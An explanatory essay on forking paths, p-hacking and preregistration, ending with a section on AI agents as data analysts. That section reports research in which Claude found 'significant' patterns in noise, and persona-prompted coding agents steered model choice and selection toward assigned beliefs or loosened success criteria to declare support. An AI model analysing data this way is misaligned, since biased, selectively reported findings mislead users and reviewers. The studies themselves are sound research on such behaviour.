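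Beall and Tracy's idea was that reddish colours signal sexual interest. They combined red and pink, but an effect for either colour alone would also have supported the idea. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. A US government health website gives days 10 to 17. A team led by Kristina Durante published a very similar study of fertility and voting in the same journal in the same year. It compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Beall and Tracy also had a rule for excluding women too close to the start of their period, but 9 of the 24 students should have been excluded under this rule and were not.

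The two samples also allowed other analyses. If only the students had shown the effect, the researchers could have argued that older women, many of them married, have less reason to attract men. Durante's team did report opposite effects in single women and women in relationships, and made that contrast their main finding.

Beall and Tracy objected that they had run their studies "with the sole purpose of testing one specific hypothesis". Daryl Bem, whose experiments on extrasensory perception Gelman and Loken also discuss, had defended his work similarly. He had reported that students could guess the future position of erotic pictures on a screen but not of other pictures, and he said his hypothesis had been about erotic pictures from the start.

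Gelman and Loken accept what both say about their motives. They reply that a hypothesis formed in advance still leaves most of the analysis undecided. Researchers could insist that they would have analysed any data in the same way, but Gelman and Loken find this implausible when similar studies follow different rules and nobody wrote the rules down beforehand. Researchers could instead concede that different data would have led to a different analysis, and argue that a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this argument, but researchers who make it can no longer claim that such a result would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

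The argument depends, awkwardly, on what people would have done with data they never saw. Gelman and Loken respond that p-values depend on unseen data too. In this case there is also some direct evidence. Tracy and Beall ran a new study and found no effect, which led them to hypothesise that the effect depends on the weather. They reanalysed their earlier data and found preliminary support for this, then ran another study, with 209 participants, which also supported it. Gelman pointed out on his blog that they got different data and did a different analysis.

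Tracy and Beall also pooled all four of their samples (779 people) and reported that the original effect remained. With peak fertility defined as days 7 to 14, the odds of wearing red or pink were 1.76 times higher at peak fertility (p = 0.046). The corresponding figures in the two original samples were 3.85 and 8.67. The pooled data include those samples, so this isn't an independent confirmation, and a p-value of 0.046 is so close to the 0.05 threshold that a little flexibility in the analysis could have produced it. The effect may still exist, but the original p-values are poor evidence for it.

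### Why Bonferroni needs a list

The analyst who chose between men and women could easily have corrected her result. There were two paths, so a cut-off of 0.025 would have kept her error rate just below 5%.

In the shirt study, one might count three definitions of the colour, two sets of comparison days, two ways of handling the women who broke the exclusion rule, and four ways of treating the two samples (either one alone, both together, or the difference between them). Together these give 48 analyses and a Bonferroni cut-off of about 0.001. But this list includes only some of the alternatives that critics happened to think of. Adding a comparison of married with single women would double the number of analyses and halve the cut-off. Beall and Tracy could not have supplied the true number either, because different data might have suggested analyses that never occurred to them.

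Simmons and colleagues rejected correction for this reason. They added that without an agreed way to count the choices, researchers could also adjust the count to get the answer they wanted.

Rubin (2017), in *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem*, thinks some paths can be counted. For example, a researcher who takes the logarithm of her scores only if they are too skewed has two possible tests. In a summary of the paper, Rubin recommends dividing α by two for one such fork and by four for two forks. Three forks make eight possible tests, and he calculates that these raise the error rate from 5% to 33.66%.

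That figure is $1-0.95^8$, which would be correct if the eight tests were independent and the researcher declared a finding whenever any of them was significant. A researcher who follows a rule about skewness runs only the test it selects, whether or not that test helps her case. If skewness is unrelated to whether the groups appear to differ, her error rate stays at about 5%, as it did for the analyst who tossed a coin, and correcting for the fork would only reduce her statistical power. Bonferroni is easiest to apply to forks like this one, which do the least harm, because the number of possible tests is known. Rubin accepts that when researchers keep trying analyses until one is significant, nobody can say how many tests to correct for.

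### How much difference the choices make

Simmons and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of four common choices. For each combination of choices, they generated 15,000 data sets containing no real effect, usually with 20 observations in each of two groups, and recorded how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

| Choices open to the researcher | False positives at α = 0.05 | False positives at α = 0.01 |
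|---|---|---|
| Outcome: either of two related measures, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Sample size: ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Gender: ignore it, control for it, or test whether the effect depends on it | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Conditions: run three, then compare any two or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
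| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Each choice looks fairly harmless, but a researcher who uses all four is more likely than not to find an effect that isn't there. Even with a stricter threshold of α = 0.01, her false-positive rate is more than four times the usual 5%.

These are the rates for someone who exploits every option and reports whatever works, so they don't tell us how many published findings are false. On the other hand, researchers have many more than four choices. Simmons and colleagues looked at how about 30 articles on reaction times dealt with extreme responses. They found six definitions of "too fast" and twelve of "too slow", which already makes 72 combinations. In another of their simulations, a researcher who starts with ten observations per group and tests again after every additional one, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time.

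They also showed that this works outside a simulation, with a real experiment that appeared to prove something impossible. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

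Every statement in that account was true. Simmons and colleagues then published a fuller version. The study had included 34 students and a third song, details the first account left out. The researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants and stopped when it suited them. They had also asked ten other questions, any of which might have served as an outcome or a control. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). They proposed requiring all researchers to disclose such details, including all variables, all conditions, and the results without any control variables. A reader of the full version would hardly be fooled, even without a corrected p-value.

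### Whether the error rate really rises

Rubin rejects the idea that flexibility of this kind usually inflates error rates. In the 2017 paper he argued that forking paths are a problem only if one interprets a test by its error rate over many repetitions of the study, as the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson did. In Rubin (2024), *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, he argues that the error rate is not usually inflated on their interpretation either. He reasons that the researcher's claim concerns the test she reported, so her α refers to an imaginary series of repetitions in which she always runs that test. In the Beatles study, she would adjust for father's age in every repetition, and she would be wrong 5% of the time.

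On this view, the 60.7% applies to a different claim, that the song had an effect in at least one of the possible analyses. Rubin points out that researchers rarely make such a claim. He gives the example of someone who tests for a gender difference in liking for ice cream in several European countries and reports only the result for France. He thinks this may mislead readers about Europe, but not about France.

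The men in the drug trial are in the same position as France. Among the repetitions in which the analyst tests the men because their difference is larger, the test is significant 9.75% of the time, even though the drug does nothing and her claim is only about men. Rubin is right that we can imagine a researcher who would have tested the men whatever the data showed, and that her error rate is 5%. But readers see the results of the analyst who chose after looking at the data, so they need to know that analyst's error rate.

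When the choice is unrelated to the result, Rubin's 2024 position is correct and improves on his earlier calculation. He also accepts that selective reporting can mislead, though he attributes the damage to mistakes of theory rather than a higher error rate. He supports open data and publishing many alternative analyses, so he and his opponents recommend some of the same practices.

Rubin's other suggestion is to stop using fixed error rates. Ronald Fisher treated a p-value as a graded measure of the evidence in one sample, to be weighed with the plausibility of the hypothesis and the number of tests. Bayesian methods combine the evidence with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible effect was beforehand. Rubin argues that neither approach requires considering tests that nobody ran.

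Gelman and Loken apply the Bayesian approach to Bem's result. His students guessed the position of the erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If every true success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the students really did better than chance is over 99%. With a prior that reflects the long record of failed experiments on extrasensory perception, the same data are much less impressive. Gelman and Loken also say that a proper Bayesian analysis has to include all the comparisons in the data, not just the one the researcher highlights. Simmons and colleagues worry that the choice of a prior gives researchers another degree of freedom. Bayesian methods remove the need to imagine what the researcher would have done with other data, but the researcher still has to choose what to analyse.

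### One data set, many teams

Several projects have given the same data to many teams and compared their answers, because nobody can observe every analysis a single researcher might have run.

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the first large study of this kind. They asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 29 different models, according to *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). Twenty teams found a significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for these players to almost three times the odds.

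Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of people making decisions about gambles, along with nine hypotheses about which brain regions would be active. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, according to the review *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. The teams broadly agreed on four of the hypotheses. For each of the other five, between 21% and 37% of the teams reported a significant result. Teams could disagree even when their brain maps looked very similar before they decided which activity counted as significant.

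Breznau and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data from many countries. Most were experienced, and 83% had taught data analysis. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant.

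The teams did not need a particular result in order to publish, so their disagreement shows that competent people can reach different conclusions from the same data without p-hacking. The amount of disagreement doesn't measure bias, because estimates could vary widely around the right answer or, if all the teams relied on the same flawed data, agree closely on a wrong one. Bias enters when someone chooses among the possible results. A researcher who saw all the immigration estimates before settling on a method could support either side. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* argues that academic careers currently reward this kind of selection, since small data sets and flexible analysis produce surprising results that journals like to publish.

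The teams' own opinions could also have influenced their choices. In the football study, the analysts' prior beliefs did not explain why their results differed. In the immigration study, Breznau and colleagues found that the teams' decisions about test design explained very little of the variation. However, when George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed that study, they found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams who opposed it. The immigration study therefore probably also contained some bias, which nobody could have detected from the spread of results alone.

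Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, considers the spread less alarming than it looks. The data contained several measures of immigration and six measures of support for social policy, covering areas as different as pensions, housing and jobs. Teams that chose different measures were testing different hypotheses, and there is no reason immigration should affect support for all these policies equally. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation in social science rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. In that situation, researchers have a general hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

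Engzell's point weakens the conclusion that scientists can't agree on the answer to a well-defined question. It also supports Gelman and Loken, because an imprecise hypothesis is one of the main reasons a researcher has so many paths to choose from.

### Mapping the paths

A single team can explore many of the paths with a multiverse analysis, in which the researchers list the reasonable options at each decision, run every combination and report all the results. For the shirts, this would mean publishing all 48 analyses. If 45 of them pointed the same way, the choice of days or colours would matter little. If the effect appeared only when red and pink were combined and certain women stayed in the sample, readers would see that the result depended on those two decisions.

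Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed a version called specification-curve analysis. A "specification" is one complete set of choices. The researchers sort the estimates from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve, with marks underneath to show which choices produced each estimate. They can then test the whole curve at once:

1. Run all the specifications on the real data and count how many are significant in the predicted direction.
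2. Shuffle the data so that any real effect disappears, for instance by randomly reassigning who received the treatment.
3. Run all the specifications again on the shuffled data and count the significant results.
4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets with at least as many significant results as the real data.

This gives one p-value for the entire set of specifications. Like the minP method, it accounts for the overlap between them, because the shuffled data go through the same analyses.

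Rubin made three criticisms of reporting alternative analyses in this way. First, a result might have p = 0.003 with transformed scores and p = 0.030 without, and look robust because both are below 0.05, although the weaker one would fail a correction for two tests. Second, the alternative analyses show only how much the result varies within one sample, not how much it would vary if the study were repeated. The joint test partly answers both points, because it judges the specifications together and its shuffled data sets roughly imitate repetitions in which there is no effect. His third criticism, that some of the alternatives are simply worse analyses, is harder to answer. Running a test on badly skewed data because someone else might have done so adds nothing useful, and if most of the specifications measure the outcome poorly, a real effect may seem fragile. Counting the specifications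 that support a result is therefore not enough, and researchers have to defend each option they include in a multiverse.

In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) recommends showing all the relevant comparisons and, ideally, combining them in a multilevel model. Multilevel models suit comparisons between groups, such as men and women or married and single people, where it makes sense to pull extreme estimates towards the average. They are less obviously suited to 48 versions of the same comparison.

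All these methods cover only the listed paths, and researchers who write the list after seeing the data can choose paths that favour their result. A published list is still better than a single p-value, because readers can examine it and try the options it omits. Researchers who commit to one analysis before they see the data, as in preregistration, don't need to list the others.

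## Preregistration and Registered Reports

A preregistration is a public, dated commitment to hypotheses and analyses that researchers make before they see the data, usually by posting it on a website called a registry. Before their study of shirt colours, Beall and Tracy could have written down which colours, comparison days, exclusions and samples they would use. This would have committed them to one of the 48 possible analyses, whatever the data looked like. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the plan replaces $T(y;\phi(y))$ with $T(y;\phi)$, for which the p-value is valid.

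A preregistered plan can contain branches, such as taking the logarithm of the scores if they are too skewed, because the rule for choosing between them is set in advance. It can also fix the sample size, so that researchers don't stop collecting data when the results look favorable. They can still run any other analysis, as long as they label it exploratory.

A Registered Report goes further. *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to offer the format in 2013, and it works roughly like this:

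1. The researchers send the journal their question, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan, and the researchers revise it.
3. The editor accepts the paper in principle.
4. The researchers run the study and write it up.
5. Reviewers check that they followed the plan, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result.

### Commitment, record and reward

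Preregistration and Registered Reports combine three remedies. One is commitment, which addresses forking paths because a researcher who has fixed her analysis in advance can't exploit choices like the four that Simmons and colleagues simulated.

A researcher can preregister trials of 20 inert drugs, follow her plan in every trial, and still publish only the one that gives a positive result. If all 20 plans are public and she can't delete them, readers can find the other 19, but somebody has to check.

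She would still have a reason to leave the 19 trials unreported, or to depart from her plans, because journals prefer positive results. If a journal accepts her paper before the results are known, most of that reason goes away. Some remains because a striking result will still attract more attention than a null one.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted registration before psychology did. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers have to declare a trial's primary outcome, the measure by which it will succeed or fail. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome,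 compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%.

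This comparison is between two periods, and registration wasn't the only thing that changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in the use of placebos, since about the same share of trials used one in both periods. They could not rule out that better routine care had made it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, or that the institute's closer involvement in the later trials mattered, and they say their design does not allow causal conclusions. The funding dates raise another doubt, because 12 of the 25 registered trials were first funded before 1997, when the registry did not yet exist. Their researchers must have registered after the work had begun, and may have entered an outcome they had chosen years before.

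Other medical comparisons disagree. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). But by subtraction, the rate was about 69% in trials registered only after researchers had begun to measure the primary outcome. Registering that late commits researchers to very little, so part of the gap probably reflects differences between researchers who register and those who don't. In trials of new cancer drugs, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials favoured the drug as often as unregistered ones.

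### How many results are positive

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is hard to believe on its face. If a share $\pi$ of the tested hypotheses is true, and researchers report everything, the share of positive results should be

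$$(1-\beta)\pi + \alpha(1-\pi).$$

At 80% power, the share of positive results can't exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. To reach 96%, psychologists would need at least 96% power and hypotheses that are practically always true. A share of 44% is quite possible, and at 80% power it would mean that about half of the hypotheses were true.

Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias, less inflation of error rates, or both plausibly explain the gap. But researchers chose which format to use, and those who choose a Registered Report may be testing riskier ideas or trying to replicate findings they already doubt. The format also combines a commitment to a plan, a record of that plan, and acceptance before the results are known, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters.

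In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, and almost every submission has needed revision. Nobody can change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt compared the registered studies with unregistered ones from the same journals and years, and summarised earlier comparisons.

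| Studies | Who reviewed the plan | Positive, preregistered | Positive, not preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Registered Reports (Scheel and colleagues) | Journal reviewers | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology, 1976–1992, an early form of Registered Report | Journal | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Parapsychology, 2012–2025 (Wiseman and Watt) | Registry administrators | 16% | 46.6% |
| Psychology, registry only | Usually nobody | about 68% | about 68% |

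Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries help only if someone scrutinises the plans. The table fits that conclusion but rests on a few comparisons, none of them randomised. Watt co-founded the registry she was evaluating, and she and Wiseman coded the results themselves. They also counted results posted on the registry even if no journal had published them, whereas the unregistered studies all came from journals. Some of the gap between 16% and 46.6% may therefore arise because the registry made unpublished results public, not because researchers committed to their plans in advance.

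Parapsychology is useful here for the same reason as the dead salmon. If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of hypotheses should pass a significance test by chance. Hypotheses in the unregistered studies passed at nine times that rate, and those in the registered studies at three times. Preregistration can't stop a participant from picking up ordinary sensory clues or fix poor randomisation. Some null results may also be missing from the registry, since eight of its 53 confirmatory studies had not yet returned results and researchers had discontinued another five.

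Preregistered studies also tend to find smaller effects, as the winner's curse would predict. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found a median effect of 0.16 in preregistered psychology papers and 0.36 in others.

### Plans that don't bind

In economics, researchers can preregister a trial without saying how they will analyse it, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information and a detailed analysis plan is optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) used this to separate the effect of registering a trial from the effect of committing to an analysis. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

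Their main method looks at results close to the significance threshold. Without selection, results that just reach p = 0.05 should be about as common as results that just miss it, so a surplus on the significant side suggests p-hacking or publication bias. Preregistered trials had nearly the same surplus as the rest, but among them, the share of near-threshold results that were significant was about ten percentage points lower for trials with a plan. A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.67 for trials without preregistration, 2.09 for preregistered trials without a plan, and 1.38 for those with a plan.

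This is decent evidence that registration without a plan achieves little, but weaker evidence that plans work. Brodeur and colleagues found no difference at the 10% significance threshold. Near the 5% threshold, trials with plans were significantly better than trials registered without one, but not significantly better than unregistered trials. They had not planned this part of the study in advance and call it exploratory. The difference may arise because careful researchers write plans, while those who register only because a journal requires it do the minimum. Requiring everyone to write a plan might then do less than the comparison suggests.

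Researchers who preregister often depart from their registrations. About a third of the estimates in the preregistered economics papers concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight papers reported no registered outcome at all. Estimates matched vague registrations slightly more often than specific ones (74% against 68%), presumably because a term like "health outcome" covers many measures. In medicine, Wiseman and Watt report, the published primary outcome differs from the registered one in around a third of preregistered trials. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study of survey experiments by Franco and colleagues, in which about 40% of the papers left out some experimental conditions and about 70% left out some outcomes.

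Some departures from a plan are sensible, such as when participants drop out or a better method becomes available. Brodeur and colleagues predicted in their own plan that they would have more than 400 articles, but they ended up with 314, as they state in a footnote. Readers who know about a change can judge whether it matters. Economists have no established custom of reporting changes, so readers often have to compare the plan with the paper themselves.

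### The retraction of a paper on rigour

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that seemed to vindicate the reforms. Four laboratories had spent six years discovering 16 new effects and replicating them, using preregistration, large samples and open methods. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded, and UC Santa Barbara announced the result as an "existence proof". The 17 authors included Brian Nosek, the director of the Center for Open Science and a leading advocate of preregistration, and Leif Nelson, who co-wrote *False-Positive Psychology*. The team stated in the paper that they had preregistered all of its analyses.

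The laboratories had not preregistered replicability as an outcome, though it became the focus of their paper. Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, pointed out that the project had set out to study the "decline effect", the idea that merely investigating a phenomenon could make it shrink in later studies. The laboratories found no support for this idea, and their paper left most of those results to the supplement.

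In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, Jessica Hullman (2023) went through the project's public files and found a 2018 plan for an analysis that ended up in the appendix and a 2019 plan for exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. The team added the code for the main results about a year later. This left many analysis choices open, because there are several ways to define a successful replication. The paper counted any replication that was significant in the predicted direction, including those in which a laboratory repeated its own study. It could instead have counted replications that agreed with the earlier result.

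The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The editors cited false statements about preregistration, outcomes and analyses chosen "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting. According to *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), all the authors accepted the retraction because of the incorrect statements about preregistration but disputed the other criticisms. In their defence, replicability was not a completely new interest, since a member of the team recalls in the Center for Open Science's *The decline effect* that they had wondered from the start whether rigorous methods could make the decline disappear.

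One retraction can't show how well preregistration works on average, but it does suggest that a claim of preregistration can reassure people who have not read the plan. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Hullman (2024), who later served as a reviewer in the journal's investigation, suspects that the authors' reputation made reviewers less inclined to look for the plan. Because the files were public, critics could eventually see that no plan matched the analysis. Hullman says the process took more than seven months.

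Even a proper preregistration would not have supported the paper's central claim that rigorous practices caused the high replication rate, because the project had no comparison group of studies done without those practices. This is the main objection in an early version of the critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023).

### Whether preregistration is the right remedy

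Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that preregistration doesn't make a weak theory good. If a theory doesn't specify which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, preregistering "days 6 to 14" makes the test valid but leaves the choice arbitrary. A null result would be weak evidence against the theory, since its supporters could blame the choice of days.

Suppose that one in ten of the 1,000 candidate drugs in the earlier example works, and that researchers exploit all four of the choices in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues. About 546 (60.7%) of the 900 inert drugs would pass, and even if all 100 working drugs passed too, about 85% of the findings would be false. Strict preregistration at 80% power would reduce this to 36%. Reducing it further to 6% would require half of the tested hypotheses to be true, which depends on better theories. Szollosi and colleagues are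 right that preregistration can't supply those, but the reduction it does achieve is still worthwhile.

Defenders mostly concede the point about theory and reply that preregistration is a tool for a specific problem. A commenter on Hullman's 2024 post adds that it may also improve science indirectly, because researchers have less reason to run bad studies if they can no longer get impressive results from them. The same commenter worries that reformers have sometimes promoted preregistration as a way to do solid science without rethinking theory and measurement.

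Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make a more technical objection in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. They dispute the claims that researchers must never use the same data twice and that exploratory work implies poor statistics. Valid inference does not strictly require preregistration. For instance, the analyst who chose between men and women needed only a stricter cut-off. Researchers can also explore one half of their data and test what they find on the other half.

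*The torture of straw men*, a reply by an advocate of the reforms, complains that these claims resemble but do not match the ones he had made. Another, more practical answer is that a stricter cut-off requires a list of the possible analyses, which researchers seldom have, and a plan written in advance makes the list unnecessary. If a researcher has a complete list, or can show that she kept half of the data untouched, preregistration adds little to the validity of the test.

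### Conditions for preregistration to work

When a researcher preregisters a study, the data must not exist yet, or she must have no access to them. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if its researchers registered it before it ended. Only 29 of the 83 trials were registered before they began. When the data come from a public survey, as in the immigration study, readers have only the researcher's word that she had not looked at them before filing her plan. She can solve this problem by having someone else hold the data until she has filed it, or by studying something that has not happened yet, such as the next election or the behaviour of an unreleased AI model.

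The plan must also be specific enough to limit the researchers' choices during analysis. A good test is whether a stranger could run the analysis from the plan alone and get the same number. Naming the outcome as "incidence of cardiac arrest" comes much closer to this than "health outcomes", but a complete plan also needs the exclusions, the statistical model, the sample size and any correction for multiple tests. Writing a plan this detailed takes time, and Brodeur and colleagues note that this is a heavier burden for researchers with few assistants. The same standard applies to commitments that developers make before AI safety tests.

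Someone other than the researcher has to check the plan before the study and compare it with the paper afterwards. Wiseman and Watt doubt that large registries could review every submission, and suggest small registries for particular fields instead. Reviewers of Registered Reports are well placed to do both, because they approve the plan before they see the finished paper.

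## AI agents as data analysts: the same problem at machine speed

An AI agent for data analysis is a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. It can turn a data set and a question into a finished report in minutes. It has to make the same kinds of choices as a human analyst about exclusions, measures and models, but it can try many more options. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski reports giving Anthropic's model Claude a data set of pure noise. Claude reported "significant" patterns and offered an explanation for each.

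### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's results depend on the beliefs it is assigned. They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affect teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and one who wanted much looser ones.

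Each agent ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and followed the same routine:

1. It read its persona, the question and a description of the data.
2. It fitted ten statistical models and logged the results.
3. It reviewed everything it had done so far and fitted ten more, until it had completed ten rounds.
4. It chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

With 20 agents per persona, this produced 160 reports. Miao and colleagues dropped the 23 that failed a review for major errors and compared the rest.

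The immigration data came from the same international survey that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. Among the 42 teams with a clear political stance, the pro-immigration teams' average estimate of the change in support for welfare programmes, for each percentage point that immigrants add to a country's population, was 2.8 percentage points (0.028) higher than that of the anti-immigration teams. The gap between the two groups of agents was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. Agents with opposing personas also reported different results on the other three questions.

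The agents disagreed even more about statistical significance. The average test statistics of the two sides were 5.7 standard errors apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The agents' results still differed in the expected direction, by 0.008. Both sides had the same shuffled data, so this gap can only have come from their choices. The survey has about 152,000 respondents, but immigration varies only between those 107 combinations, so an agent can find plenty of chance patterns.

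In another version, every agent had to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the foreign-born share of the population on a combined score for welfare support. The gap was similar, so a preregistration that named only the outcome and the main variable would not have prevented it.

The prompts pushed the agents toward p-hacking without telling them to do it. The pro-immigration persona approaches data analysis from her political perspective and trusts her own judgement about which findings are credible. The agents were reminded to "recall your perspective" at the start of every round and told that different control variables can change the sign of a result. The 72% therefore applies to agents that both hold a belief and have to search through 100 models, and it may not apply to an agent whose user merely mentions her politics.

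### Exploration and selection

In studies of human teams, researchers usually see only the final analysis. The agents' logs made it possible to split the gap into two parts. Let $g_1$ and $g_{10}$ be the differences between the two personas' average estimates in the first and last rounds, and $g_{\text{final}}$ the difference between the findings they chose to report. Then

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_1 + \underbrace{(g_{10}-g_1)}_{\text{exploration}} + \underbrace{(g_{\text{final}}-g_{10})}_{\text{selection}}.$$

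On all four questions, $g_1$ was close to zero. In each case, the gap then grew substantially over the rounds as the agents tried different kinds of models, and grew substantially again when they picked one to report.

In one example of exploration from the logs, two agents fitted nearly the same simple regression and got a small negative effect of immigration. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries had probably distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them in the next round. The objection was reasonable, but the anti-immigration agent had no reason to raise it because it already had the expected result.

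The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative effects, while models that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

Publishing all 100 models would expose selection, the familiar part of p-hacking. Exploration is harder to deal with because an agent's early results influence which models it tries later. Even if the agent publishes every model it ran, readers still get a biased sample.

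### What a reviewer can see

An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%). The AI reviewer passed the two sides' analyses at about the same rate, so sloppier work on one side doesn't explain the disagreement.

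These pass rates show that a reader of the final report would seldom have found grounds to reject it, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. Another agent had already audited each analysis and corrected its statistical inference where necessary. The reviewers saw a summary of the model but not the search that produced it, and were told to pass anything a competent researcher could defend. They also often disagreed with each other. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (70%), but because most analyses passed, two reviewers passing analyses at random at these rates would agree more than 60% of the time.

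Each agent's search took about 15 minutes and cost about \$1.68. Someone who wanted a particular answer could run 20 agents and look through 2,000 models for less than \$35.

### Estimates and verdicts

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration survey and got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI, 20 times each under three prompts. The first was neutral. In the second, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the third, they told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched this hypothesis. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

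| Agent | Neutral prompt | Stated belief | Instruction to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed which models the agents used but had no detectable effect on their average estimates. The small changes in their conclusions could easily be due to chance. The explicit instruction reversed Claude Code's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates, and the share that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%.

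Claude Code used these estimates to reach a different conclusion, mostly by not stating in advance what would count as support. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as requiring significant negative effects on at least four of the six survey questions. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 8 did. At least 10 of the 12 runs with no rule declared support. Three other runs loosened their criteria. In one, the agent acknowledged that the answer depended on which summary it used, then chose a count of results over the combined score, which was the main test in its plan.

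Several differences could explain why beliefs had a much larger effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment. They compared two opposing personas, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one persona with a neutral prompt, which should give a smaller gap. Alizadeh and colleagues also averaged the estimates from all the statistical models in a run, which would hide an agent's preference for one convenient model at the end. Their prompt stated the belief once, whereas Miao and colleagues made their agents work through ten rounds and repeated the belief in each. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents also ran on newer language models. In the first round of Miao and colleagues' experiment, before the agents had seen any results, beliefs also made almost no difference. The simplest reading is that a belief has little effect on its own and more when an agent repeatedly revises its analysis in light of the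 results.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested the two agents in 640 runs, using eight prompts and four papers that had reported null results. Some framings led the agents to search for large estimates. According to Miao and colleagues, explicit prompting inflated the estimates, while merely telling an agent which direction to expect had modest effects. This fits the table's results for the stated belief and the explicit instruction, at least for Claude Code.

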